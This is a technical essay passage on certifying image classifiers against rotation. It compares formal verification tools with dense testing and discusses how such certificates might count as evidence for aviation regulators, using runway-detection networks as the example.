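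An individual guarantee is difficult for two reasons. First, verification is slow. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second leaves 0.033 seconds for each, and Super-DeepG takes 0.40 seconds even for an MNIST digit. Second, and more basically, the correct label is unknown during operation, so a verifier can only show that the network's prediction stays the same over a range of angles. A network that confidently reads a 3 as an 8 at every angle would therefore pass.

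### Certificates in aviation

In aviation, certification usually means that a regulator has approved a product. A mathematical certificate could be one piece of evidence for that approval. In Ladner and colleagues' report, Collins Aerospace, which supplied a VNN-COMP benchmark, says that developers of safety-critical functions have to use high-assurance design and verification methods to get approval. It describes assessing a network's correctness and robustness as an important step in showing that the network has no unintended functions.

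Although the Collins networks use sensor readings rather than images to predict how long a mechanical part will last, the properties specified for them are a useful model. They include robustness to changes of 5% to 40% in a few readings, and rules requiring the predicted lifetime to fall within an expected range under given conditions. An engineer who knows the part can judge whether these requirements make sense.

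A rotation certificate needs the same kind of justification for its range of angles. Durand and colleagues refer to the *operational design domain*, the set of conditions in which a system should work. If an aircraft may bank by up to 5° on its final approach, the verifier should cover at least 5° in either direction, plus any error in the camera's mounting. The ranges in most experiments in this field, such as 30° for MNIST and 10° for CIFAR-10, are convenient for comparing tools and don't come from an operating requirement.

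Durand and colleagues cite two 2024 documents, the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance for "level 1 & 2 machine-learning applications". They say they started with a low-criticality function, the runway classifier, because of the recommendations in these documents. The citations don't mean that either regulator has accepted a geometric certificate as evidence, and the classifier's low certification rates would make a weak case for accepting one.

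Cohen and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, aim to verify networks that locate a runway during landing. So far they have certified only classification, and they name object detection as the next step. Detection needs a different property. When the picture rotates, the label "runway" should stay the same, but the runway's position should move. If $b(\theta)$ is its true position at angle $\theta$ and $\tau$ is the error the system can tolerate, the verifier has to show that

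$$\lVert f(g_x(\theta)) - b(\theta) \rVert \le \tau \quad \text{for all } \theta \text{ in the range}$$

The target now depends on the angle. A runway corner 100 pixels from the centre moves by about 1.7 pixels per degree. An enclosure with linear bounds keeps the angle as a variable, so a verifier can compare the output with the moving target. A box discards the angle, so the angle range would have to be split into intervals short enough that the target stays almost still within each one.

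### Is dense testing enough?

With a single parameter, a sceptic can reasonably ask why anyone needs a proof. Testing a digit every 0.01° from −30° to 30° takes 6,001 runs of the network, which is little work for a graphics card. At any angle in between, the picture is at most 0.005° away from a tested one. With the slope limit of 27 per radian for a 28-by-28 image, no pixel can differ from its tested value by more than

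$$27 \times 0.005 \times \frac{\pi}{180} \approx 0.0024$$

or about 0.6 of a grey level. A failure between the tested angles would require the network to change its answer because of differences too small for most cameras to record reliably.

Testing also runs the deployed code, with its actual rounding, resizing and pixel conventions, so it catches errors that you can't find with a proof about a model. It works for networks of any size. For MNIST rotations, random testing suggested the right answer years before Cohen and colleagues proved it. A gap of 0.01° is a minor concern compared with the doubts about padding, camera noise and future images.

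One reply is that the gap isn't always harmless, because tiny changes can alter a network's answer. One VNN-COMP benchmark excludes CIFAR-10 photographs on which an attack with noise of a single grey level succeeded. An attacker chooses such noise carefully, and a rotation is unlikely to reproduce it by chance. But calling this unlikely is a judgement about the network's behaviour, which the tests were supposed to establish.

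How much a narrow failure matters also depends on how the angle varies. If 6,001 random tests find no failure, they show with 95% confidence that the network fails at no more than 0.05% of angles, or 0.03° in total. This is probably good enough for that image if the angle varies at random, as it does for a camera that sways continuously. But an attacker could search for the failing angles, and a camera with a bent bracket could stay at one of them for months.

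A proof can take less computation than dense testing. If the verifier can show at each tested angle that noise of 0.0024 doesn't change the label, the grid of tests becomes a proof for the whole range. Longer splits can do the same in fewer steps. On a network trained for certification, FGV covers the range from −30° to 30° with 240 splits. An interval calculation takes about as much work as two ordinary runs of the network, so the proof takes about as much as 480 tests, far fewer than the 6,001 in the dense grid. For large networks without certified training, testing still takes much less computation, and it is often the only method that works.

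Additional parameters make the grid less convincing. Testing rotation, scaling and shearing at 6,001 values each would take more than 200 billion tests, so a practical grid has to be far coarser, which leaves larger gaps between the tested pictures. The number of splits also grows, but each split covers everything inside it, so a proof leaves no gaps even when its splits are fairly long.

SobolBox, a VNN-COMP entry, tests a network at well-spread sample points, searches near the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as proven if it finds no violation. Its developer openly describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". Under the competition's scoring, claiming a proof gains points on average if the claim has more than a 93.75% chance of being right, because one wrong answer cancels the points from fifteen right ones. That threshold may be reasonable for a competition, but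 a developer of a landing system would need a much higher one.

When only the angle varies, it therefore makes sense to run the dense test first, on the deployed code and preferably with some photographs from a tilted camera. If the network fails, a proof is pointless. If it passes, a proof can rule out failures at the untested angles, which is most valuable when even one rare failure would be unacceptable or when several parameters vary together.
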